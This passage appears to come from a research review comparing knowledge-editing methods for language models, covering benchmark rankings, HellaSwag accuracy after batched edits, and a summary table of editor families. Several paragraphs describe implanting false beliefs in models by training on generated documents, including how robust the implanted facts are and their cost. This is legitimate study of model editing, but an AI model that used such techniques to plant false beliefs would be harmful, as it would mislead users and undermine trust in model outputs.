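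This comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method changes one object for one subject, so the researchers had to break each false world into single-sentence claims. They explain that a short claim such as "the amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent" does not identify the amendment. A longer claim does, but the state that AlphaEdit records at the subject then also contains information about the preceding words, which ties the edit to that wording. Adding more reworded claims did not reliably help. The failure is therefore better evidence about complicated facts than about a simple one such as Darrieux's mother tongue, for which AlphaEdit did well in Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

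The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied how many different prompts generated them. A model trained on documents from a single prompt, which produced only paraphrases of the original description, did about as well on direct questions as one trained on the most varied set. Variety mattered for indirect questions and practical tasks. The documents' realism and the apparent authority of their sources made little difference. Training on invented conversations worked as well as training on documents, provided that the model learned to predict both the user's and the assistant's turns.

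The method also doesn't depend on a large change to the weights. With LoRA matrices of rank 1, the smallest possible, training worked poorly after one pass over the documents but well after ten. ROME also makes a rank-1 change, though to a single matrix. This suggests that locate-then-edit methods are limited more by what they optimise, and perhaps by which weights they change, than by the size of the update.

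Training on generated documents costs much more than a ROME edit. Belief in a fact usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens). Generating a full set of 40,000 documents cost about $80 with the model the researchers mostly used and $16 with a cheaper one. The trained models also tended to bring up the implanted topic when answering loosely related questions. Adding ordinary web text and a marker at the start of each document reduced this but did not eliminate it.

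False facts taught through document training held up against argument far better than those given by prompting, but not against every kind of contrary evidence. The model often abandoned the false fact when a web search result gave a detailed account of the true ones. A similar search result persuaded an unedited model of the false fact about as easily, so the edited model's reversal seems to reflect a general trust in search results.

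### Rankings change with the test

GRACE would rank first on HalluEditBench if the ranking used the original question, but last if it used the other five question types. Pohl and colleagues show that an editor's rank also depends on the metric, the evaluation procedure and the number of facts edited together. They checked by hand a rule that recent datasets favour, searching the model's output for the edit target, and found that it tends to count wrong answers as successes. Park and colleagues' stricter rule rejects any output that mentions the original answer, so it tends to count correct answers as failures.

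The effect of batch size is clearest in Pohl and colleagues' tests of general ability. After editing GPT-2 XL, they ran it on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a text, so guessing scores 25 percent.

| HellaSwag accuracy (%) | 1 edit at a time | 64 edits | 2,048 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 44.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| MEMIT | 40.0 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| In-context editing | 39.4 | 39.0 | 38.6 |

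The unedited model scored 40.0 percent. LoRA ranked first with single edits and last with 64, when the model was close to guessing. At that point, the model would have failed a multiple-choice test of the edited facts whether or not it had learned them. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL scored 19.6 percent on CommonsenseQA, which is no better than chance on a test with five options. This suggests that multiple-choice results from such small, early models can reveal little about an edit.

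No study has tested every family of editing methods in all four formats. The table below combines results from different models, datasets and scoring rules, so it shows roughly how each family performs, but its percentages cannot be used to rank the families. "Untested" marks combinations of family and format that none of these studies scored separately.

| Editor family | Completion | Open question | Multiple choice | Yes/no or true/false |
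|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate-then-edit | Strong: 98% for MEMIT in Llama | Strong if the edit was a question (78% for AlphaEdit); little tested if it was a statement | Mixed: 79% for AlphaEdit; ROME and MEMIT had at most slight average gains in HalluEditBench | Weak to moderate: averages of 15 to 65% in Liu and colleagues' tests |
| Hypernetwork | 53% for a version of MEND retrained on MULFE | 73% for RLEdit | 42% for RLEdit | Untested |
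| Fine-tuning on the edit alone | 68 to 76% on MULFE | About 60% for FT-M in two models | Slight gains or losses in HalluEditBench; better when Guo and colleagues changed only the fact-lookup layers | Slight gains or losses in HalluEditBench |
| Memory-based (GRACE) | Untested | Best on the edited question, poor when reworded | Below the unedited model | Below the unedited model |
| In-context editing | 85% on MULFE | Second only to GRACE in HalluEditBench | Part of a clear average gain in HalluEditBench | Part of the same gain; 70% on DocTER in LLaMA3.1-8B |
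| Context distillation | 73% for SIDE | 60% for SIDE; 97 to 99% with background stories | Untested | Untested |
| Synthetic documents | Untested | Strong, except for some implausible facts | Similar to open questions in a 70-billion-parameter model | Untested in replies; strong on an internal probe |
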